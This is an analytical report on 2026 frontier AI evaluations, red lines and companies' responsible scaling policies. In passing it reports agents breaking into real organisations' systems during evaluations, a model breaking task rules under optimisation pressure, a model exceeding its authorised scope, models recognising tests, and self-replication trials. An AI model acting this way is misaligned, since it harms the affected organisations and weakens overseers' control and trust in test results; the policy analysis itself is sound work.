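By the same standard, two successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate of 3% to 56%, and three in ten with a rate of 7% to 65%. AISI's results therefore do not establish that Mythos Preview was better at this attack than GPT-5.5. Testers would need to see 72 failures in a row to bring the upper limit on the true success rate below 5%. The average number of steps completed is more informative for tracking progress because it includes failed runs.

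Results also depend on how testers count successes. In the cyber tests for its system cards, Anthropic gave models up to 30 attempts and reported whether any succeeded. As in the earlier replication example, a model can then pass with a low success rate per attempt, which suits an early warning threshold. However, the trend is somewhat unclear from the cards. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that a Claude model had solved a network challenge unassisted for the first time, and in November it again reported this as a first, in the same words.

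OpenAI has classified models at two of its own cybersecurity thresholds, High and the level above it, Critical. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published in February, it treated a model as High for the first time, again as a precaution. In August it said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, and on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it named Astra its first Critical model. Both thresholds concern attacks that a model carries out largely without human help, but Critical covers attacks on well-defended real systems. The simulated network had no defenders, so tests on it could not have shown whether a model had reached Critical.

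### Automating AI research

When Anthropic tested Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, its threshold for AI research was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic used a set of short research tasks to rule out this ability, and considered any model that scored below 0.6 safely under the threshold. Opus 4 scored 0.355 in May 2025, and Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 six months later. Opus 4.5 also passed most of the thresholds in a separate set of engineering tasks. In one task, the threshold was a 100-fold speedup, and Opus 4.5 made the code run 252 times faster.

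Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.5 had still not reached the research threshold, because the tests contained only short tasks of the kind a junior researcher does every day. To support this judgement, the company surveyed 18 of its technical staff, most of them among the heaviest users of its coding tool. None thought the model could fully replace a junior researcher, although two called it a near-complete replacement with meaningful caveats. Half estimated that it had at least doubled their productivity.

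Such estimates are weak evidence. In a study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex tasks, although they believed it was making them faster. The 18 people surveyed also worked for the company whose threshold was at stake. But their doubts about long projects agree with the rest of the evidence. They found that the model did well on clearly specified tasks but lacked a colleague's grasp of the overall goal.

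More recently, Anthropic has said that having Claude write most of its code has made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to The Next Web. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures, so the exact share may be unreliable.

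The two claims do not conflict. Suppose the 26% is a share of working time, Claude finishes that work instantly, and people do the rest at their old speed. The overall speed-up would then be:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

Research would be about a third faster. Claude would have to take on half of the work to double the pace of research this way. In practice, models also speed up work that people lead, so the pace could double sooner. But the gain would be smaller if Claude mostly leads tasks that were never holding the research back.

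### Self-replication

In December 2024, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University claimed in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that AI had already crossed the red line on replication. They tested two models with openly published weights, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. They connected each model to software that let it run commands on a computer, and instructed it to replicate itself. The Llama model started a separate working copy of itself in 50% of trials and the Qwen model in 90%.

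The dispute is about whether this is the replication that people fear. The researchers told the models to replicate and gave them the tools and a computer that already held the models' files. The models did not have to steal protected weights, pay for a server or keep a copy running while someone tried to shut it down. Their task was closer to installing software, which is ordinary for a model that can program. But these models have open weights, which anyone can already get without stealing them. The experiment showed that the models could complete the last technical step without help, and the Beijing signatories had not required a model to overcome security.

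AISI's RepliBench tests more of the obstacles to self-replication than the Fudan trials did. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI found that two models had reached success rates above 60% by 2025, up from about 5% for the best models in 2023. Models still struggled with the late steps, where the Fudan models had the most help, so the high success rates in the Fudan trials probably overstate what those models could have done outside the experiment.

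### What weakens the tests

Many tests are now too easy to show differences between strong models. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, has 322 questions about fixing failed experiments, on which experts average about 22%. Anthropic used this average as a threshold, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 had passed it before Opus 4 existed. Hindustan Times reports scores of 55% to 61% for the latest models working alone. A regulator can no longer judge how dangerous a new model is by whether it passes a threshold this low.

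Scores can also be too high. Models may have seen the questions in training, a problem that most developers neither track nor disclose, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Anthropic found that models could do very well on some of its computational biology tasks by searching the literature instead of carrying out the analysis. It also dropped two versions of its code-speed test after prompts that kept urging the model to find further improvements led it to break the rules.

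Poor elicitation can make a model look less capable than it is. On Anthropic's research tasks, Opus 4 scored lower than the older Sonnet 3.7, which had reached 0.440. Anthropic suspected that this was partly because it had tuned the prompts and settings for the older model. A regulator who looked only at the scores would have concluded that the newer model was further from the threshold.

Results also depend heavily on the compute budget. Folkerts and colleagues found that raising it from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A model can therefore fail the network attack at one budget and complete it at another. Few testers publish enough detail for outsiders to judge whether they used as much compute as a serious attacker could.

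Some models can also tell when someone is testing them, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to sort transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently in it, but its good results are less reassuring. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, although this is difficult for dangerous situations that real users are unlikely to present, such as an unguarded copy of the model's own weights.

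Finally, the tests contain too few long tasks. METR's measurements become unreliable above 16 hours, and Opus 4.5 exceeded the limits of Anthropic's short research tasks. The dangers behind the red lines mostly involve weeks or months of work. Longer tasks cost more to design and run, so testers can afford fewer attempts at each, which makes the results less certain.

### Whether models have crossed the Beijing lines

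The answer for each of the five IDAIS red lines depends on how broadly one reads it.

| Beijing line | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Replication and self-improvement | Crossed, if a model only has to start a copy of itself | Not shown, if it must act without human approval or help |
| Power seeking | Arguably crossed, if unauthorised access counts as undue power | Not shown, if the gain must be large or lasting |
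| Weapons of mass destruction | Crossed for some models without safeguards, on Anthropic's assessment | Not shown, if a person must succeed in the laboratory |
| Cyberattack | Probably crossed, if the ability is enough | Not shown, if one attack must cause serious losses unaided |
| Deception | Unknown | Unknown |

For cyberattack, the broad reading is closer to the text because the Beijing signatories prohibited the ability itself. OpenAI's declaration about GPT-6 Astra implies that the model can attack well-defended systems by itself, which could cause serious losses. For replication, the text supports the narrow reading because the Fudan researchers approved the copying and helped by setting up the computer. The same exemption applies to self-improvement because people at Anthropic still supervise the research that Claude leads.

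The weapons red line prohibits an effect on people, so a model that has the knowledge would not cross it if its safeguards work. Anthropic's assessment therefore implies a breach only if someone can steal the model or get round its safeguards. Zhang, Knight and colleagues found that getting round safeguards may not be difficult, as 89.6% of their participants reported little trouble getting relevant information despite them. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* found no public evidence that an AI agent has begun a biological weapons project on its own or obtained materials for one, so that risk remains hypothetical.

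The red line on power seeking concerns conduct, and the evidence on it comes from accidents. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents had broken into the systems of real organisations during evaluations. The agents gained unauthorised access, which increased their power in the ordinary sense. Whether that increase was "undue" in the signatories' sense depends on whether the line covers access that an agent seeks only to finish its task. Excluding such access would be odd, because an agent could pursue almost any harmful gain as a step in some task.

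Tests cannot establish that a model has not crossed the red line for deception, because successful deception leaves no sign. Some models already have a considerable ability to recognise when they are being tested, which is one precursor to deception. In November 2026, the World Internet Conference said the conditions that could trigger loss of control, deception and self-replication were still insufficiently understood.

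## What responsible scaling policies promise and how far the promises have held

Anthropic kept an if-then commitment in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models had. Such a commitment needs a threshold, a test, a safeguard, and someone to decide whether the safeguard is good enough. It also matters who can change the commitment, which is usually the company that made it.

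### One commitment from threshold to release

The threshold concerned help with CBRN weapons for people with basic technical training. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, specified its tests in advance, but the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. In October 2024 Anthropic therefore began requiring anyone who wanted to release a model without extra safeguards to show that the model was far enough below each threshold. Anthropic could not show this for Opus 4, so the commitment took effect.

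The required safeguard was AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which combines a deployment standard against misuse with a security standard against theft of the weights. Anthropic published its plans for ASL-3 in 2024 and keeps them on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). Against misuse, it planned access limits for different kinds of user, classifiers that check prompts and answers in real time, slower monitoring of finished conversations, and rapid fixes for new jailbreaks. Its plans against theft included requiring several people to authorise access to the weights. The policy barred Anthropic from releasing Opus 4 without these safeguards, but allowed it to release even a model with the dangerous ability once both standards were in place.

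On 14 May 2025, eight days before the release, Anthropic changed the commitment without anyone having to waive it. It revised the security standard so that ASL-3 no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that biological misuse was more likely to come from many users with a working jailbreak than from a stolen model, and that few employees could steal one. The reasoning is sound for this threshold, but the company relaxed a safeguard just as it was due to take effect, without needing any outsider's agreement.

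The same is true of the current policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development continues. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the company's directors. A risk assessment needs approval from the board and the trust only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers already impose.

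Anthropic has reported some breaches of its own rules. In a review of the policy's first year, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late, had replaced some autonomy tests without updating the policy, and had left out basic elicitation techniques in some evaluations. The 2023 policy also called for a sixfold safety buffer in effective compute between a model that passed the tests and one that would be dangerous, but the tests in one domain were not designed to establish that buffer. Anthropic judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk.

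It then dropped the sixfold figure, on the grounds that the science of evaluation was too immature to predict the right buffer. The number had at least allowed outsiders to work out how much time a warning would give. In an example in version 3.4, Anthropic describes normal progress as a ninefold increase in effective compute per year. At that rate, a sixfold buffer lasts:

ln 6 ÷ ln 9 ≈ 0.82 years

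This is about ten months, or five if progress were twice as fast. Since October 2024 Anthropic has asked for only informal estimates of how its models will improve, so outsiders can no longer do this calculation.

### What the companies have published

Sixteen companies promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework. METR's comparison of company policies, updated in December 2025, lists twelve, from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. METR found that their common elements are capability thresholds, security for model weights, deployment safeguards, conditions for halting deployment or development, thorough elicitation of model capabilities, a schedule of tests, internal accountability, and a procedure for updating the policy.

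A policy can contain all these elements and still be vague about each. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would reach 52%, so companies could improve considerably by learning from one another, but nearly half of what the graders wanted was missing from all twelve policies. Almost no company had set a numerical limit on acceptable risk, named a capability level at which it would pause development, or looked systematically for unknown risks.

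These percentages depend on the choice of criteria, many of which would be disputed by a company that considers the nuclear industry a poor model for AI. They also measure what policies say rather than what companies do, so a company could score well with a precise promise and then break it, while another with a vague policy might behave cautiously. The percentages predate the changes that the largest developers made in 2026.

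The table compares the three developers' policies. Anthropic's version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's version 2 dates from April 2025, but the company was rewriting it by August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Google DeepMind published its third version in September 2025. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a year later Google strengthened its security requirements and added "tracked" levels below some of its critical ones.

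| Company and domain | Threshold | Required response | Exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known chemical and biological weapons | Model significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | No guarantee against attackers who adapt |
| Anthropic: novel chemical and biological weapons | Model can replace scarce, world-leading specialists on a well-funded team | Extend ASL-3-strength protections to more uses and advise policymakers | Stronger security is only a recommendation to the industry |
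| Anthropic: misalignment in high-stakes settings | Model could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely | Report on abilities, behaviour and monitoring | No guarantee, since models may detect and manipulate tests |
| Anthropic: automated research | Models could replace all research staff, or AI doubles the pace of progress | Security projects, full logging, alignment tests, outside review | Promises delay only in certain competitive situations |
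| OpenAI, High: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Model could amplify existing routes to severe harm | Safeguards before deployment | May adjust if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| OpenAI, Critical: the same domains | Model could open unprecedented routes to severe harm | Safeguards during development too, and a halt until the company has defined them | As for High |
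| Google DeepMind: CBRN weapons, cyberattack, manipulation | Model adds to expected harm on a severe scale | Stronger security and a safety case before release | Earlier text made adoption partly dependent on other companies |
| Google DeepMind: AI research, misalignment | Model greatly speeds up or automates AI research, or could undermine human control | Security and safety cases, including for some internal use | As above |

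Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, the domain in which OpenAI first placed a model in its highest tier. A developer that followed Anthropic's policy could therefore build a model like GPT-6 Astra without its hacking ability crossing any threshold.

### Whether a company's threshold is a warning or a red line

A threshold is a red line if a company must give up any model that crosses it, whatever the benefits and whatever its competitors do, and an early warning if the company may continue after adding safeguards. The lower tiers are clearly early warnings, since OpenAI releases models that it treats as High and Anthropic releases models under ASL-3. A red line would more likely be found in the highest tiers.

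Anthropic's highest tier is automated research. One way to cross it is for models to become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is for Anthropic to observe or expect a doubling of the pace of progress, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. "Double" here means fitting two years of progress into one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold:

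9² = 81

A year with 27-fold growth would be only one and a half times as fast as a normal year with 9-fold growth, because 27 = 9^1.5. Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress, since research needs other inputs.

If the threshold is crossed, Anthropic promises ambitious security research, records of all critical development work, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and outside review of its published risk reports. None of these commitments requires it to stop. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) aptly calls it an "early warning threshold". Anthropic suggests that earlier, more easily measured thresholds with milder duties might be sensible.

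An appendix to the policy contains two promises to delay when Anthropic is about to build a model above the research threshold, but both depend on the competition. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if even one competitor is close behind and careless, which is when a race would be most dangerous.

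The standard of evidence narrows the promises further. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, and would then rely on its best judgement. But a commitment to delay that applies only when there is "clear" or "strong" evidence will seldom bind a company that is unsure about its rivals. This reverses the burden of proof Anthropic applied to Opus 4, when uncertainty about the model's ability was enough to trigger safeguards.

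OpenAI's Critical tier is closer to a red line. Version 2 of its framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has defined safeguards and security controls adequate for that level. This has the same effect as a prohibition until OpenAI decides that it knows how to make such a model safe. When Astra met the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that it would strengthen the safeguards for the model's release. It treated the threshold as a warning that set demanding conditions on release.

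Google DeepMind's structure looks most like the Venice design. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model against the critical capability levels and the lower tracked levels in CBRN. Rijo describes the critical levels as red lines. But a developer may still release a model that reaches a critical level if a safety case shows that the remaining risk is acceptable, so the critical levels are also warnings. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter post *Gemini 4 Argon*, notes that Google could not rule out that Argon had reached several of its thresholds, yet Google still planned to offer the model in its app and to developers.

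None of the three companies therefore has a red line in the Beijing sense. They have early warning thresholds but no fixed prohibition above them. Without an upper limit, nobody can say how large the safety margin is or whether an increase in capability has used it up. The companies can also respond to each new threshold with more safeguards, even when it would be better not to build the model.

### The February 2026 rewrite

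Anthropic's earlier policy, from 2024, came closer to an unconditional promise. In it, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models unless it had implemented adequate safeguards. But a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate.

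Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, made the competition central to the whole policy. It separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations to the industry, which the company "cannot commit" to following on its own. For models that could help create novel biological weapons, for example, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, but recommends that the industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", a standard from the research organisation RAND for resisting most operations by leading state hackers. If the recommendations describe what is needed to keep the risk low, Anthropic's own plans may not be enough.

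Anthropic's main reason is that the total risk depends on all developers. If one careful company stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace of development, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Suppose three developers each add one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. If one stops, the total falls from three points to two. The world would become less safe only if this made the other two add more than another half a point each. That could happen if they lose a rival that pushes them towards better safeguards, but the policy contains no estimate of this effect. Any developer can also make the same argument, including those Anthropic considers careless.

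According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, Anthropic had hoped that policies like its own would become voluntary industry standards or inform laws, and concluded that this had only partly happened. According to the company's review, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the policy had led Anthropic to build ASL-3 safeguards and had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, which lawmakers then drew on. But it had not produced agreement on how dangerous any given model was, especially in biology, and governments had acted slowly. Holden Karnofsky, who argued within Anthropic for rewriting the policy, thinks specific commitments were a mistake from the start and that ambitious goals work better.

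A company that promises a particular safeguard years ahead may end up with one that no longer suits the danger, and the first-year breaches Anthropic listed were mostly technicalities. A flexible policy would let its staff spend time on better tests rather than on literal compliance. But the promise to pause was meant to bind the company even when keeping it went against the company's interests, so it should have survived a change of strategy under competitive pressure.

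Mowshowitz welcomes Anthropic's candour in announcing the change in advance, but argues that the company broke promises that people had relied on for important decisions. He says this makes future agreements harder, both between companies and with governments. In a second post on the rewrite, he calls version 3.0 "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because it rests on Anthropic's own idea of a strong argument and the company can change the contents whenever it likes. He also relays the objection that if a company does not trust itself to measure the capabilities that would trigger a pause, outsiders have little reason to trust its judgement that no pause is necessary.

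The rewrite did add some obligations. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are no safer. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims to argue that misalignment in its models poses little risk, the first being that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities. The report resembles the safety case that the Venice signatories wanted, except that no regulator has to accept it. The policy requires a full external review only if the report covers models above the research threshold and leaves out information that matters for judging the risk, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for one at any time.

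Anthropic also maintains a roadmap of public safety goals, which it describes as goals to be graded rather than hard commitments. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic reports that it met one of these goals on 6 October, nearly three months early, by completing an automated system for finding jailbreaks. It judged the result itself, by comparing the system with outside participants in its bug bounties, which pay people who find ways past the safeguards. Better internal testing for jailbreaks is also one of the measures Anthropic promises at its research threshold, so the company had part of its response ready before the warning came. Preparing early in this way shortens the delay that a safety margin has to cover.

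OpenAI had made its commitments depend on competitors almost a year before Anthropic's rewrite. In April 2025 it wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed. It would also announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Google DeepMind had written in February 2025 that its adoption of its framework might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar protocols.

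These conditions require OpenAI to announce and defend each exception, so its clause leaves it less freedom than Anthropic has by making no promise. But if several companies reserve the right to relax their safeguards when a rival does, the least careful developer can lower the standard for all of them. Suppose a rival releases a model with weak safeguards, and OpenAI lowers its own halfway to the rival's level. A third company with the same clause can then cite both to justify lowering its safeguards. Each step may add little risk over the one before, as with the successive models in the earlier example that each stayed within a limit.

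### Thresholds that change as models approach them

Anthropic has also changed two of its thresholds since the rewrite. In version 3.0, the higher biological threshold covered models that could significantly help moderately resourced, expert-backed teams cause a catastrophe far worse than COVID-19. Since version 3.3, in May 2026, the model has to substitute for the scarce expertise of world-leading specialists, of whom there might be hundreds, but the weapon only has to be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19. A model that greatly helps an expert team but cannot replace a leading specialist could therefore have crossed the old threshold and still be below the new one.

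The research threshold has changed more often. Version 3.0 set it at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that this meant progress in capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. In July it addressed the case where progress would have slowed to half its usual rate without AI, but AI keeps it at the usual rate. AI has then doubled the pace compared with what would otherwise have happened. Under version 3.4, this does not cross the threshold, because Anthropic wants to detect the beginning of runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend might just continue.

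Each of these changes has a reasonable explanation, and Anthropic publishes a record of them. It admits that the research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In February, before the rewrite, it had already said on its policy page that ruling out the possibility that a model had reached the previous research threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. But outsiders have to judge compliance against a threshold that Anthropic, the company it was meant to restrain, chose to change three times in less than five months.

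### The pauses of 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in its policy, and paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). The requirements included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger encryption of the weights. OpenAI acted before making a final determination, so it applied the more cautious of the two possible standards of proof.

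Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for deployment, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour, for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes these decisions to the evidence about Astra and to the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved in the break-in. The threshold therefore contributed to the pauses, but so did a break-in that no capability threshold had prevented.

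Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on what "halt" means. Version 2 of its framework required a halt to development until OpenAI had defined adequate safeguards for a Critical model. OpenAI stopped the work that fell short of its new requirements and let the rest continue. This is consistent with the framework if the requirements were adequate, but OpenAI wrote them in the same weeks that it was rewriting the framework. Although outsiders could see that the company had slowed down, they could not tell whether the slowdown was sufficient.

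OpenAI has since published more specific rules. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that on 18 November the company set out safeguards for research, internal use and external release. Training takes place without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research workloads, the company can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Unlike most promises in the policies, this is one an inspector could test with a stopwatch.

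Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had also withheld a model altogether, shelving the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A policy built only on capability thresholds would not have identified this behavioural problem, since a model can exceed its instructions at any level of ability.

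On 5 November, METR published its review of Anthropic's models as they stood on 15 July. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's research threshold. Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic's policy uses a slightly different baseline, which is progress without significant help from AI. METR had extensive access to internal data, but other researchers cannot fully check its finding because Anthropic redacted much of the published evidence, arguing that it would show competitors how to speed up.

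Five days later, Anthropic declared in an amended prospectus for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic had concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. The two conclusions are compatible because the policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration.

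A good early warning should lead a company to make decisions based on the models it expects. But if METR's suspicion is right, this warning came 118 days late, long enough for the length of task a model can complete to nearly double, given a doubling time of four months. The threshold gave less notice than it appeared to because the company took time to decide that the threshold had been crossed.

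Anthropic then slowed down more than its policy clearly required. On 30 November, chief executive Dario Amodei said that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if its safety and security work was not ready. The company had also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and paused general releases of new ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Staff who moved to security work found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. Amodei called the delay proactive and said that no safety incident had caused it. The delay is therefore good evidence that Anthropic is willing to pause, though it does little to show that the written policy can make it do so.

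Amodei also announced a limit on self-improvement. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research to make future models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes that legislation include speed limits of this kind, and The Straits Times reports that he recommends a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. He rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable because he fears that authoritarian states would build the technology first, but he says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

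Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days in total, while the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for everyone would add 360 to 540. This assumes that each wait delays the next generation by its full length. The true delay would probably be shorter, because researchers could continue with older models in the meantime.

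Amodei presents the 14 days, which Anthropic may lengthen, as an experiment and a small first step. The gap between 14 and 60 days follows from the reasoning of the February rewrite, under which Anthropic does less alone than it asks of the whole industry. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that setting an example will close such gaps, because a leading company that tries to draw its rivals towards better safety also makes them race faster.

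## Deriving a common minimum from the companies' thresholds

If rivals do not follow a company's example, the companies could accept a shared rule. "Harmonisation" can refer to at least three arrangements. Under identical rules, every company would use the same thresholds and tests and could not depart from them, even to be more careful. Under mutual recognition, each company or country keeps its own rules and accepts the assessments that others make under theirs. The Venice signatories wanted this for national versions of their scheme. A common floor combines a minimum threshold with a shared way to measure it.

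A common floor is a minimum level of strictness. It sets the latest point at which a company must act, and any company may act earlier, at a lower level of capability. Suppose one company adds safeguards when its model completes one in ten simulated cyberattacks, and another waits until its model completes five in ten on an easier network. Identical rules would force at least one of them to change its threshold. Under mutual recognition, each would accept the other's verdict, although neither company's test shows how a model would do on the other company's test. A common floor might require both to test on the same network and add safeguards by three in ten, and the first company could keep its stricter rule.

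In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues tried to derive common minimum thresholds from the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The project's supervisor works at CeSIA, a French AI safety centre that co-leads the Global Call for AI Red Lines. That campaign would benefit from being able to say that the main companies already accept a common minimum, so it matters how much of each threshold comes from the companies' own words and how much from the researchers' choices.

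### How differing thresholds could weaken one another

Some policies let a company relax its safeguards when a rival does, which can lower standards step by step. Anterola and colleagues argue that standards could also fall without such clauses, because outsiders cannot compare companies' thresholds. A company can set a lax threshold, release its model sooner and still claim to be as committed to safety as its rivals. A stricter company loses time without improving its reputation, so it comes under pressure to loosen its own threshold.

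There is little direct evidence that companies have loosened thresholds for this reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that found AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. They did best on marking the origin of AI-generated content, for example with watermarks, and worst on securing model weights. Outsiders can check for a watermark but not how well a company guards its weights, so the pattern fits the idea that companies neglect promises nobody can check. But good security is also expensive, which could explain the same result.

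Two models from April 2026 show how far the policies can diverge. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity, added safeguards and started an access programme for trusted users. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network, but Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so the company could restrict the model but the policy did not require it to.

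### AI research: five times the trend

All three companies have a threshold for the acceleration of AI progress, so Anterola and colleagues consider a common minimum achievable now in this area. OpenAI's Critical threshold describes a model that produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains this for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace over a year. Google DeepMind refers only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

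To compare the first two, the researchers calculated how much progress each implies beyond the normal trend. They took "several months" to mean three and assumed that the normal pace in 2024 was the same as in 2018–2024, the period Anthropic had used:

OpenAI: (5 − 1) × 3 months = 12 months of extra progress

Anthropic: (2 − 1) × 12 months = 12 months of extra progress

If "several" in OpenAI's threshold meant six months, the threshold would imply two extra years of progress and the match would disappear. OpenAI's threshold requires the extra progress in less time, so only a more capable model would meet it. Anterola and colleagues therefore treat OpenAI's threshold as the less demanding commitment and use it as the common minimum: a model speeds up AI progress to at least five times the trend rate for at least three months. Google's wording is compatible with this minimum mainly because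 it gives no number.

They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles by combining many benchmarks into one score. A company crosses the floor if:

(gain in score ÷ time between two models) ÷ trend ≥ 5

The two models must come from the same company and be at least three months apart. The trend comes from a fixed past period, because a constantly updated trend would rise with a gradual acceleration and hide it.

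For Mythos Preview, the researchers took scores from Anthropic's system card, which uses its own selection of benchmarks. Mythos Preview scored 161. Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145. For the trend they used Claude 3 Opus, with 122 points, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released 357 days later, with 138:

Mythos Preview: 16 points ÷ 134 days × 365 ≈ 43.6 points a year

Trend: 16 points ÷ 357 days × 365 ≈ 16.4 points a year

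Ratio: 43.6 ÷ 16.4 ≈ 2.66

Mythos Preview therefore did not cross the floor, which would have required a score just over 175. Comparing it with Claude Opus 4.6, which was only 61 days older and so too recent under the rule, would have given a ratio of 3.29. The scores are imprecise because the researchers had to extract them from a PDF, but this hardly affects the conclusion. If each of the four scores were off by up to one point, the ratio would lie between about 2.1 and 3.4.

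Even the lowest of these values is above two, the pace in Anthropic's own threshold. Anthropic's threshold concerns a full year, so 134 days at this pace would not be enough by themselves. But if the pace continued, the extra progress would amount to 12 months after about seven months:

12 ÷ (2.66 − 1) ≈ 7.2 months

The floor would still require nothing, however long this went on, because the ratio would never reach five. A company that progressed at four times the trend for a year would make three extra years of progress without crossing the floor. That is three times the amount used to compare the two wordings. The wordings are equivalent only in total extra progress, which the floor does not measure.

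A floor based on accumulated extra progress would avoid the problem. It would apply after three months at five times the trend, seven months at Mythos Preview's pace, or a year at twice the trend. But OpenAI has never agreed to act at twice the trend, so this floor would go beyond what all three companies have accepted.

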